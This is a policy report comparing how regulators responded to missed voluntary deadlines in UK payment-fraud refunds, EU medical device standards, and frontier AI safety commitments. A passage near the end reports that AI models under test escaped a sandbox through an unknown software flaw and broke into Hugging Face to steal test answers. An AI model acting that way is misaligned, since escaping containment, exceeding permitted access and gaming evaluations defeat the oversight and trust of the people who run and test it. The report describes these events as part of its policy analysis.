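The evaluators checked whether fraud fell most where the rule had given firms the strongest new incentives, instead of using a control group. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23%, and some made none. The five firms with the highest rates of fraud against their own customers cut those rates by 43% to 88%. At the five with the lowest, changes ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise.

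Some of this pattern would probably have appeared without the rule, because a firm with an unusually bad year tends to have a more normal one next, and firms with weak controls have the most room to improve. But the interviews are evidence that the rule also had a real effect. One firm that had not signed the code said the rule prompted a review led by its chief executive and was "the main driver behind the investment" that followed. The firm brought in new fraud-detection models and began holding risky payments. Signatories more often said the rule had sped up work they had already planned, especially on accounts that receive stolen money.

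The rule very likely caused part of the fall, but the evaluation cannot say how large a part.

### Refunds still depend on the bank

Victims got back 65% of their losses under the rule, up from 54% before it. The 65% figure covers all confirmed fraud of this kind, including some that the rule does not cover. The regulator's figure of 88% is higher because it excludes claims that firms judged ineligible.

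Refund rates varied widely around the average, from 21% at one firm to 94% at another. Former signatories refunded between 48% and 94%, and the other firms between 21% and 45%, although most of them had improved. Some of the gap comes from differences in how firms record their data, and some from how many of their customers lose money through payments the rule does not cover, such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges.

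Firms also used their remaining discretion differently. One refused more than a quarter of claims because the customer had not been careful enough, while others never used that exception. Firms identified a vulnerable customer in between 2% and 38% of claims. Those that had not signed the code deducted an excess in 93% of cases, against 53% for former signatories. The binding rule made refunds less uneven, but firms still had to judge what counted as gross negligence or vulnerability.

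### Benefits against costs

Higher refund rates were worth an estimated £39 million a year to victims. The total that firms paid in refunds did not change, because fraud fell, but firms spent more on preventing fraud, handling claims and reporting data. Frontier Economics compared these extra costs with the fall in fraud.

| Estimated effect | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in fraud since 2023 | +73 |
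| Firms' extra spending | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit from these two items** | **+17 to +29** |
| Similar fall in fraud not yet reported | +18 |
| Rise in fraud through payments abroad, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit with both assumptions** | **−4 to +8** |

Losses from payments abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several fairly stable years. Most people the evaluators interviewed believed that fraudsters were moving to payments the rule did not cover, but nobody could measure how much of the increase the rule had caused. Fraud through cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from about £59 million to £153 million. However, it had been growing since early 2023, and the main estimate already includes much of it.

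Frontier Economics concluded that the net benefit was probably positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule. This is plausible but hard to test. The estimate also leaves out the distress that victims avoided and the inconvenience to customers whose genuine payments banks delayed. The rule looks worthwhile so far, but on the less favourable assumptions it may only have broken even financially.

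### The industry's objections

Banks warned in 2018 that refunds would make customers careless, but there is little evidence of this so far. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims by value because the customer had not been cautious enough, although some firms said this exception was hard to use even when they suspected carelessness. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the policy, and people who don't know about it are unlikely to take more risks because of it. Carelessness could increase as more people learn about the policy.

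Another worry was that customers would invent frauds to claim refunds. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value for this reason. A few firms suspected that false claims had increased but lacked the evidence to reject them.

The fear of slower payments was partly right. Firms now question or delay more payments, mainly risky ones such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges, but use of Faster Payments has kept growing.

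Cost remains a serious concern for some firms. Most firms' annual refund costs fell, or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but three firms had larger increases, one of them 2.6% of revenue. Smaller and growing firms said the extra costs were harder to absorb. Britain's share of global investment in financial technology fell from about 12% before 2023 to 7–8% from 2024. Frontier Economics found no evidence that the refund rule caused the fall, and pointed to higher interest rates and other market conditions.

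The evaluation did not settle the industry's complaint that the rule puts all the responsibility on payment firms. The regulator had not asked the evaluators to compare the rule with alternatives. About 30% of fraud by value starts on online platforms and another 31% with calls and texts, but neither technology nor telecoms companies share the cost of refunds. The complaint is a good argument for involving those companies too, but a weaker one against making banks pay, since banks can stop a payment or close a fraudster's account.

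### A name check that nobody wanted to launch first

British banks used to ask customers for the name of the person they were paying but did not check it. The money went to whichever account matched the sort code and account number. Under Confirmation of Payee, before a customer pays someone new, their bank checks the name with the receiving bank and warns the customer if it does not match the account.

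The service works only if both banks have it, so no bank had much reason to adopt it first. The same was true of the common European payment system.

The voluntary timetable for Confirmation of Payee was loose, so the industry missed an expectation rather than a firm public deadline. An industry forum published a design in December 2017, and in February 2018 the Payment Systems Regulator expected the service to be available that year. But the draft refund code published in September left the start date blank. In November the regulator's *Consultation on general directions on implementing Confirmation of Payee* (2018) reported "considerable uncertainty" about timing, because some firms had plans and others did not.

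The regulator had the power to act this time, and in the same consultation it proposed ordering all firms that used Faster Payments or CHAPS to answer name checks by 1 April 2019 and to start sending them by 1 July. Most respondents supported an order in principle, but many objected to the dates. The Building Societies Association called the timetable "heavy with risk", because about 300 firms would have to build and test a system from a design released only in October 2018. Others worried about the cost to small firms and about technical documents that were still changing.

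In *Confirmation of Payee*, published in May 2019, the Payment Systems Regulator accepted objections that its dates were unachievable and narrowed the order to the six largest banking groups. These groups sent or received about 90% of transactions, but some of those transactions had a smaller firm at the other end, so the order guaranteed a check on fewer than 90%. Smaller firms could join when they were ready, and many used types of account that had no technical standard yet.

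This approach risked pushing fraudsters towards firms without the check. The regulator expected little such movement, and thought any shift would give smaller firms more reason to join. It estimated a net benefit of £150 million if the six groups would otherwise have introduced the service a year later, and £1 billion if they would never have introduced it.

In August 2019 the Payment Systems Regulator gave the six groups until 31 December to start answering checks and until 31 March 2020 to start sending them. In February 2020 it made exemptions easier to get, so that some banks would not have to spend time and money on accounts where the work was not worthwhile. Which? objected that scammers would target the gaps. The regulator kept the change but promised to attach a new deadline to every exemption of this kind (Payment Systems Regulator, *Confirmation of Payee*, 2020). When the pandemic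 disrupted banks' work that spring, the regulator said it would take no formal action over delays before the end of June.

The relief does not seem to have caused a long delay. Credit Connect's *PSR outlines Confirmation of Payee plans* (2021) reported that coverage was widespread by July 2020 and that banks were making more than a million checks a day by late 2021.

The name check went from proposed order to widespread use in about 20 months. The refund rule took 44 months from the regulator's first formal proposal, in February 2021, to its start. The existing power explains part of the difference, but the name check also had a nearly finished technical standard and involved much less argument about who should pay.

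Starting with six groups protected most customers early, but the remaining firms took much longer, and the regulator had to issue further orders to bring in hundreds of smaller firms. According to Frontier Economics, expansions in 2023 and 2024 raised coverage to around 99% of Faster Payments transactions.

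## European medical device standards, 2017 to 2026

Britain's payments regulator took about 20 months to get a name check working, using a power it already held. The European Commission has had a similar fallback power over medical devices since 2017, when the EU passed its Medical Devices Regulation and a companion law on diagnostic tests of samples such as blood. Most of the standards that should explain the two laws are years late, yet the Commission has used the power only in a few narrow areas, and in one of them it missed its own legal deadline.

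### From a request to a citation

The device law relies on harmonised standards in the same way the EU's toy rules do. The maker of an artificial hip, for example, must show that the hip's risks are acceptable when weighed against the benefit to the patient, and a standard sets out the tests for the joint and its materials.

MDCG's *Guidance on standardisation for medical devices* (2024) comes from a group in which national authorities meet under a Commission chair. It describes how a standard gains its legal effect:

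1. The Commission sends a standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies that cover medical devices. They can accept or refuse it.
2. Their technical committees draft the standards, mostly in parallel with the international bodies ISO and IEC. They then add an annex that matches each clause to the legal requirement it covers.
3. Consultants working for the Commission check each draft at three stages.
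4. CEN or CENELEC publishes the finished standard and proposes it for citation.
5. The Commission makes a final assessment and decides whether to cite the standard in the Official Journal, in full or with restrictions.

Manufacturers get the presumption of conformity only after the last step, so a standard can be finished and in everyday use without giving them that presumption.

The last step became more demanding after the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that a cited standard forms part of EU law and that the Commission must check it thoroughly. Since December 2018, the Commission has issued a formal decision for each batch of citations instead of the simpler notice it used to publish.

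### A late request and a refusal

The EU adopted the device law in April 2017 and planned to apply it from 26 May 2020. The Commission announced in August 2017 that it intended to request the standards, but it did not adopt a formal request until 15 May 2020, 11 days before the planned start. By then the EU had postponed the law by a year because of the pandemic.

CEN and CENELEC had until 17 June to accept the European Commission's standardization request, according to Medtech Insight's *Commission Invites European Standards Bodies To Accept MDR/IVDR Standardization Request*. They refused on 16 June. Medtech Insight wrote in *What Next For Standards As CEN/CENELEC Reject MDR/IVDR Commission Request?* that the timetable now looked untenable even for the most urgent standards.

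The standards bodies faced no penalty for refusing, because they are private organisations and EU law lets them turn down a request. The Commission had to negotiate a second request, which it adopted on 14 April 2021, six weeks before the law began to apply. The two bodies accepted it in May.

The new request asked the standards bodies to revise some 201 existing standards and write 27 new ones over three years (Mezher, 2021, *Commission adopts new standardization request*). Most of the work was therefore updating standards written for the EU's older device laws. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 14.4.2021 on a standardisation request* (2021) set a deadline of 27 May 2024. It also acknowledged from experience that deadlines might need adjusting, and told the standards bodies to report promptly if they needed more time.

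CEN and CENELEC needed more time. On 27 May 2024, the day the standards were due, the European Commission adopted an amendment that moved the deadline for certain standards to 2028 and kept its standardisation request valid until December of that year. Both organisations accepted the extension four weeks later.

### From none to 65 standards

When the device law began to apply on 26 May 2021, the Commission had cited no standards under it. It cited the first five in July, four on sterilisation and one on testing whether a device irritates the body.

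By October 2024, the European Commission had cited 26 of the 277 items requested for devices (9%) and 15 of the 49 requested for diagnostics (31%), according to its *Standardisation state of play* (2024). A Commission list generated on 17 June 2026 contains 65 different device standards in force (European Commission, 2026). If the request still covers 277 device items, that is about 23%.

| Date | Device standards cited |
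|---|---|
| 26 May 2021 (law begins to apply) | 0 |
| End of 2021 | 5 |
| End of 2022 | 16 |
| End of 2023 | 17 |
| 27 May 2024 (original deadline) | 25 |
| October 2024 | 26 |
| End of 2025 | 36 |
| 17 June 2026 | 65 |

Progress was very uneven. The Commission added only one standard between late May 2022 and early March 2024, but it added 29 in the first half of 2026. If it kept up that pace, it would have cited about 225 by the end of 2028. At the average pace since October 2024, the total would be about 125. Neither forecast reaches 277, though both are crude because the Commission cites standards in batches.

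The order of citation also matters, because some standards affect far more products than others. The standards for quality management and risk management, which apply to almost every manufacturer, were cited in 2022. Medical face masks were not covered until October 2025, and artificial hips and knees not until January 2026. The June 2026 batch covered breast implants and included the main safety standard for medical electrical equipment. That month, the list still had no standards for heart valves, device software or active implants such as pacemakers, although the European Commission's *CEN-CENELEC Technical Committees / Bodies for healthcare standards, and their harmonised standards* (2024) includes all three among the requested standards.

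### Whose delay it was

The Commission's 2024 presentation divided the causes between itself, the standards bodies and others:

- The Commission blamed its own "long and complex procedures" for publishing citations, and difficulties with parts of the standards system that it runs, including the consultants and an online platform.
- CEN and CENELEC had too few resources and too few experts on their technical committees, and their own procedures for drafting and adopting standards were also long.
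- European standards depended on work at ISO and IEC, and several court rulings had changed how the system operates.

The presentation included no estimate of how much each cause contributed, but the dates on the standards allow a rough check. Of the 12 device standards that the Commission newly cited in January 2026, 11 were texts or amendments dated 2024, so at least 13 months passed before each was cited. CEN and CENELEC may have spent part of that time correcting texts or answering the Commission's questions, but much of the wait came after the main drafting had ended. The wait may since have shortened, because 13 of the 14 standards newly cited in June 2026 were dated 2025.

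Drafting was also slow, even for a standard that engineers had used for years. The main electrical safety standard goes back to 2006, but adapting it took until 2024, the date of its latest European amendment. The Commission did not cite it until June 2026.

The Commission was partly responsible for the missed deadline. It took three years to send its first request, then spent an unknown part of the following years processing what it received. Manufacturers had little reason to stall, since they were already subject to the law and stood to gain from the standards.

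### Working without the standards

A manufacturer could still sell a device without a cited standard, but had to do more to prove that the device met the law. The MDCG guidance lets manufacturers use an uncited European standard, an international standard or their own method. They must then show that their choice is adequate, for instance through a deeper risk assessment or an analysis of the gaps between the standard and the legal requirements.

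A company that made a catheter in 2023 could assess the plastic under the international standard for biological safety. But the Commission did not cite the European version of that standard under the new law until June 2026, so following it gave no presumption of conformity. The company therefore had to explain in its technical file how the tests covered each legal requirement.

Private certifiers, known in EU law as notified bodies, then review the evidence for all but the lowest-risk products. They have to take available standards into account but cannot insist on a particular one. Manufacturers must by law consider the state of the art, which people in the industry commonly take to be the newest edition of a standard. Even so, a certifier has to judge whether an uncited standard is enough, and two certifiers may disagree.

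The Commission called the shortage of cited standards one of the most significant problems in applying the two laws, especially for manufacturers and certifiers. Small companies probably suffered most, since each had to make its own case that its devices complied, when following a cited standard would have been enough. According to the Commission, small and medium-sized firms make up about 90% of Europe's medical technology industry, and most have fewer than 50 employees.

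Patients kept some protection while the standards were missing because the underlying duty still applied. In that respect the delay was less serious than the collapse of Do Not Track, where firms had no obligation to stop tracking unless there was a standard. The delay mainly burdened the people who had to prove or check compliance, but it also hurt patients if a manufacturer gave up a product because proving compliance was too expensive.

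### Why older devices got more time

The EU also extended the period in which manufacturers could keep selling devices approved under the old laws. This extension and the one for the late standards have different causes, although some of the new dates for selling devices also fall at the end of 2028.

In its 2025 reform proposal, the Commission gave three reasons for the longer transition periods: the new law demanded much stronger evidence, including for devices already on sale; there were too few certifiers to review them all; and many manufacturers were not ready. Together these problems could have caused shortages of important devices.

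The EU passed the main extension for medical devices in March 2023, 14 months before the standards were due, so a missed standards deadline cannot have triggered it. Devices now have until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk, and diagnostics until the end of 2027, 2028 or 2029. Manufacturers must meet certain conditions to use the extra time.

Missing standards may have worsened the shortage of certifiers, because a file without a presumption of conformity takes longer to review. But citing every standard on time would not have created more certifiers or clinical evidence. By December 2025, national authorities had approved 51 certifiers under the device law and 19 under the diagnostics law. The Commission described the repeated extensions as a short-term solution that could not fix the underlying problems.

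### A fallback with few conditions

Article 9 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) lets the Commission adopt common specifications without first sending a standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC or waiting for a deadline to pass. It can do so when no harmonised standard exists, when the relevant standards are insufficient, or when it needs to address a public health concern. It must first consult the MDCG and then win a vote in a committee of member states.

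A device that follows a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a cited standard. But while manufacturers may ignore almost any harmonised standard, they must follow a common specification unless they can justify another solution that is at least as safe and effective. This makes the fallback closer to a binding rule than the standard it replaces.

With no standards cited in May 2021, the first condition was met across the whole device law. Yet by July 2024, according to the MDCG, the Commission had used common specifications for three subjects:

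| Subject | Why the Commission acted | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing of single-use devices | A separate article required it | August 2020 |
| High-risk diagnostics, such as HIV tests | It was mainly continuing specifications from a 1998 law | July 2022 |
| Products without a medical purpose | A separate article required it | December 2022 |

The device law specifically ordered the Commission to write rules for products without a medical purpose and for reprocessing single-use devices, which means cleaning and sterilising them so that a hospital can use them again. The diagnostics rules continued a system that had existed for years. None of these three sets of rules was an emergency replacement for standards that CEN and CENELEC had failed to deliver.

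The same guidance notes that several other EU laws, including those on batteries, machinery and AI, give the Commission a similar fallback. By mid-2024, the Commission had never used it under any of them.

Staffing may explain why the Commission did not write hundreds of specifications itself. It had up to seven consultants to check healthcare standards, and it reported that the committees drafting them were short of experts. Writing specifications would have required many of the same people. The FDA had run into the same problem decades earlier. Manufacturers could also still reach the market by other routes, which made the work less urgent.

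### The Commission misses its own date

The rules for products without a medical purpose are an example of a regulator writing the requirements itself from the start. The device law covers certain products that work much like medical devices but that people buy for other reasons, including coloured contact lenses, dermal fillers, liposuction equipment, hair-removal lasers and devices that stimulate the brain through the skull.

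The device law applied to products such as fillers sold purely to smooth wrinkles only once common specifications for them took effect. Until then, other consumer safety rules covered these products, but manufacturers could not get them certified under the device law, even voluntarily. Ordinary devices had to comply with the law even when a standard was missing.

Legislators therefore gave the Commission until 26 May 2020 to adopt the specifications, then extended the deadline to 26 May 2021 because of the pandemic. The Commission adopted them on 1 December 2022, 18 months after the later deadline.

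The Commission adopted the delayed common specifications for Annex XVI products after somebody threatened to take the matter to the EU's Court of Justice. Medtech Insight's *Delayed Implementing Regulation On Annex XVI Common Specifications Finally Adopted* called such a threat unprecedented in the troubled introduction of the device law, and reported that it had "paid off" for manufacturers. The threat was possible because the law required the Commission to act by a set date. Nobody could have made the same complaint about the hundreds of missing standards, because under Article 9 the Commission "may" replace them but doesn't have to.

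It is hard to know how much the threat sped things up, because the Commission may already have been close to finishing. But the case suggests that outsiders have more leverage over a regulator that must act by a set date than over one that may act but has no deadline. The outsiders who benefited here included the companies awaiting regulation.

The finished rules were fairly detailed. According to RAPS's *EU issues implementing regs for devices without an intended medical purpose*, every manufacturer must plan its risk management, identify hazards, judge whether the risks are acceptable, control them and keep reviewing them after sale. Further rules cover particular products. A maker of contact lenses, for example, must consider whether the shape could irritate the eye and whether long wear increases the risk of damage.

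A second regulation, adopted alongside the specifications, raised the risk class of some products. Fat-removal equipment moved to the second-highest class and brain stimulators to the highest, so their makers faced stricter checks.

The specifications applied from 22 June 2023, about 25 months after the missed date. As first adopted, the rules let manufacturers that needed clinical studies keep selling a product until June 2028 if it had been lawfully on sale before June 2023 and they did not change it significantly. The delay to full protection could therefore be much longer than the Commission's 18 months.

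### When a new fallback may start

More recent EU product laws spell out when the Commission may step in. Under the 2025 Toy Safety Regulation, it can write common specifications only after requesting a harmonised standard, and only if one of these things has happened:

- No European standards body has accepted the request.
- The requested standards were "not delivered within the deadline".
- The standards do not comply with the request.

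There must also be no cited standard covering the same requirements, and the Commission must not expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

These conditions make a missed deadline an explicit trigger, which the 2017 device law does not do. They also restrict the Commission more than that law does. Applying them to the history of device standards shows how they could work in practice.

The Commission could not have used such a fallback between 2017 and May 2020, because it was itself late and had not yet sent a request. The refusal of June 2020 would have met the first condition, but the Commission would still have had to decide whether it expected citations within a reasonable time. In May 2024 the Commission extended the standards bodies' deadline when they were about to miss it. Since the trigger depends on the deadline in the request, an extension can prevent the fallback from being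 used.

A standard that waited a year for citation would also count as delivered. The toy law's conditions work well when a standards body refuses a request or delivers late, but much less well when the Commission requests a standard late, keeps granting extensions or takes too long to publish.

### The dispute over Article 9

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a broad reform of the device and diagnostics laws. The reform would loosen Article 9, giving the Commission more discretion to use common specifications. CEN and CENELEC (2026) responded in a July 2026 position paper that common specifications should remain a last resort, for use when the standards process has failed.

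One argument for discretion is speed, because a strict list of conditions can force the Commission to wait for a request to expire even when everyone knows that no standard is coming. An existing standard may also fail to address a new danger. The Commission presents the whole reform as a way to make certification simpler and more predictable. A manufacturer with an official specification knows what evidence a certifier will accept.

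The standards bodies sell the standards they publish, so they have a financial interest in keeping their role. But there are other good reasons for the Commission to write its own text only as a last resort. Most European device standards share their technical content with international ones, so a company can often use one set of tests for several markets. If the Commission wrote a different text, the company might have to test the same product twice. Experts may also be less willing to spend years on a committee if the Commission can replace their work at any time.

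Copyright makes the problem harder. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, says that a common specification that leaves out international standards may diverge from those used in the rest of the world, while one that reproduces them without payment may lead to legal disputes. Ownership of standards became a more sensitive issue in March 2024, when the Court of Justice ruled that EU citizens should have access to harmonised toy safety standards that the Commission had refused to release.

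The record since 2017 gives only limited support to the Commission's side. Article 9 was already loose enough for the Commission to replace any missing device standard, but it did not do so. The delays came mainly from slow procedures and a shortage of experts, rather than from legal conditions that more discretion would ease. The record also gives little support to the standards bodies' fear that the Commission would rush to take over their work. A future Commission with more staff could behave differently, so the wording still matters.

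### Where the two reforms stand

The device reform has moved quickly in recent weeks. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reported that the European Parliament's public health committee approved a text that largely keeps the Commission's proposal. The full Parliament was expected to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

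On 8 December 2026 national health ministers agreed the Council's position, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, welcomed parts of it but warned that fewer independent checks could leave safety gaps. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a single text, so the current Article 9 remains in force.

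A separate package, Omnibus IV, would add common specifications to 20 product laws, covering products such as lifts, radio equipment and pressure vessels. It leaves medical devices to their own reform. The Council chose the more restrictive approach for this package. It said in a press release, republished by the business association EACCNY, that it had followed the toy safety model, with common specifications "only" as a fallback when standards are unavailable or insufficient.

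Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on the package on 9 June 2026, as Agence Europe's *New wave of EU simplifications for small mid-cap companies approved* reported. The Brussels Times' *EU deal to expand small business support to mid-sized firms* (2026) reported that the deal kept common specifications as a fallback and still needed formal approval from both institutions. If both reforms pass with these provisions, the Commission will have more freedom to write specifications for a heart valve than for a lift, where it will first have to show that the standards process has failed.

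## Frontier AI developers' voluntary commitments, 2023 to 2026

Medical device makers had a legal duty to sell safe products even while their standards were late. When frontier AI developers began making public safety promises in 2023, few laws imposed matching duties on them, and the governments that collected the promises had no fallback power. The first set of promises had no deadlines, and several companies missed the second set's deadline in February 2025. Binding rules followed within a year, but they came from California, which had not been a party to either set.

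### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to report publicly on what the models could do, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy.

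The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The July version covered only models more powerful than anything already released, so a company slightly behind its rivals could launch a new model that the commitments didn't cover. In September the White House changed this for the new signatories, whose commitments covered any model more powerful than their own previous best.

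No one was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

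These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company has good reason not to disclose how it secures its model weights, and only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. Some signatories also do very little model development of their own. Even a high score does not prove that the commitments worked, because a company may have done the same things without them.

The promise to mark content is easier for outsiders to test. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) tested several hidden watermarks on small samples. Meta's audio watermark was detectable in all five original clips, but in only one of ten after the speed was changed or noise was added. Meta's image and video watermarks survived 19 of 20 such changes. The technology therefore works for some kinds of content, but the companies have not agreed on a common standard. A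 later revision of the paper adds that the watermark OpenAI introduced in 2026 applies only in the EU or to customers who opt in. The EU's AI Act requires such marking, which probably explains the difference.

### A deadline in Paris

At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Britain and South Korea nevertheless chose another voluntary agreement, this time with a deadline, for the next summit, held in Seoul that May.

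Sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework by the following summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. A safety framework is a company's own policy for dealing with severe risks, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The Seoul text, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, sets out what a company must do:

1. Assess the risks of a model before releasing it and, as appropriate, before and during training.
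2. Set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds.
4. Refrain from developing or deploying the model at all if the safeguards cannot do so.

Companies could change their approach later if they explained why in public. The agreement had no penalties, and no official body had to decide whether a framework was good enough.

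Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had such frameworks, so they had little left to do to meet the deadline. Several other companies published theirs in the week before the summit. Three days before it opened, MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined, bringing the number of signatories to 20.

METR, an American nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tracks the resulting policies in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The tracker includes any document meant to evaluate and manage severe AI risks, regardless of quality.

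| What the company published | Original 16 signatories | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| A draft in February 2025, a final version in August | xAI | – |
| Only a related document | IBM, Samsung | – |
| Nothing | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

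By this measure, nine of the original 16 appear to have met the deadline, and xAI published its final text six months late. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, as still in breach that November. This matches the tracker if IBM's and Samsung's documents are excluded.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter standard and found lower compliance. Nine days after the deadline, it checked whether each of the 16 companies had publicly fulfilled every part of the promise and concluded that ten had not, including Meta, which had published a framework. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The share of companies that kept the promise therefore depends on whether it required them to publish any framework or an adequate one, which no official body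 settled in advance.

### xAI's second deadline

In its February draft, xAI (2025), Elon Musk's company xAI set itself a new deadline by promising an updated version within three months. The draft covered only future models "not currently in development". The Midas Project took the deadline to be 10 May. Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that the date passed without a new version.

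In July 2025, xAI released its flagship model, Grok 4, without a system card, the safety report that developers usually publish with a model (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Its final framework (xAI, 2025) is dated 20 August, more than three months after the second deadline.

xAI's final safety framework was not clearly an improvement on its draft. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticizes the company for never putting the draft into practice and for dropping its thresholds for test results from the final version. METR still lists xAI among the companies with capability thresholds, so the two reviewers read the document differently.

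xAI then replaced this framework within five months. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated 31 December 2025, the day before California began requiring such documents by law. One company is a small sample, and it is easier to revise a framework than to write the first one. But xAI missed both voluntary dates for a finished text and had a new one ready for the legal date with a day to spare.

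### Publishing a framework and following it

A company can publish a framework on time and still promise very little in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The benchmark is demanding for such a young field, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so known methods could have closed many of the gaps.

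Much of the weakness was in the wording. Companies wrote that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, often without naming who would decide. Some measured their models' risk relative to models competitors had already released, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks and for halting development in eight. Cohere's framework had neither, although the company had promised at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not control.

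Vague wording makes compliance hard to judge. If a company promised only to consider a pause, outsiders can't easily tell whether it broke the promise. Reports on new models are a clearer test because the companies had committed to publishing them. xAI omitted its report for Grok 4, and as of 9 April 2025, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a key safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025) called Google's omission an apparent violation of its promises in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

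Companies can also change their frameworks instead of breaking them. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic, which had the highest-scoring framework, went from version 2.2 to version 3.4 during 2026. A revision may strengthen a policy or correct a mistake, so outsiders have to compare the versions line by line to tell whether the policy has weakened. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules and grades the main developers, warned in 2026 that many of them were quietly walking back their commitments.

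The most serious evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well two unreleased models could hack. It had switched off its usual safeguards and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards.

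The escape shows that the containment was too weak. It does not prove that OpenAI broke its framework, since a framework should require testing for dangerous abilities. Seven months earlier, Stelling and colleagues had found that safeguards against losing control of a model were still badly underdeveloped, and that companies typically described research directions in their place.

OpenAI's next step looks more like compliance. Less than a month later, it announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work until stronger security controls were in place (Fortune (2026)). Its framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches that level. But OpenAI made the judgement itself, and by then California law required it to follow its own framework, so the pause is poor evidence of what a purely voluntary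 promise can achieve.

### California makes the framework compulsory

California had tried to regulate frontier developers before the Paris deadline. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical", and Newsom vetoed the bill. He then convened a group of experts, who recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". In July 2025 Wiener rewrote a narrower and less strict bill, SB 53, based on their advice. Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

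The law covers developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, up from the $100 million in an earlier version (California Assembly). They turn several voluntary practices into obligations:

- **Frameworks.** A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.
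- **Reports on models.** Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Google and xAI had each skipped something similar in 2025.
- **Internal use.** Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* gives the default schedule as every three months.
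- **Incidents.** Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, and within 24 hours alert an appropriate authority if it poses an imminent risk to life.
- **Penalties.** The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework.

The law also protects employees who report dangers. According to a California Assembly analysis, developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The law does not prescribe what developers must promise in their frameworks, which gives cautious companies the same reason to be vague as privacy notices did in the 1990s. Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. California does not appear to have penalised anyone under the law in its first eleven months, so no court has had the chance to clarify this.

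### New York and Illinois follow

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it closer to California's law.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish and follow one | Same |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
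| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

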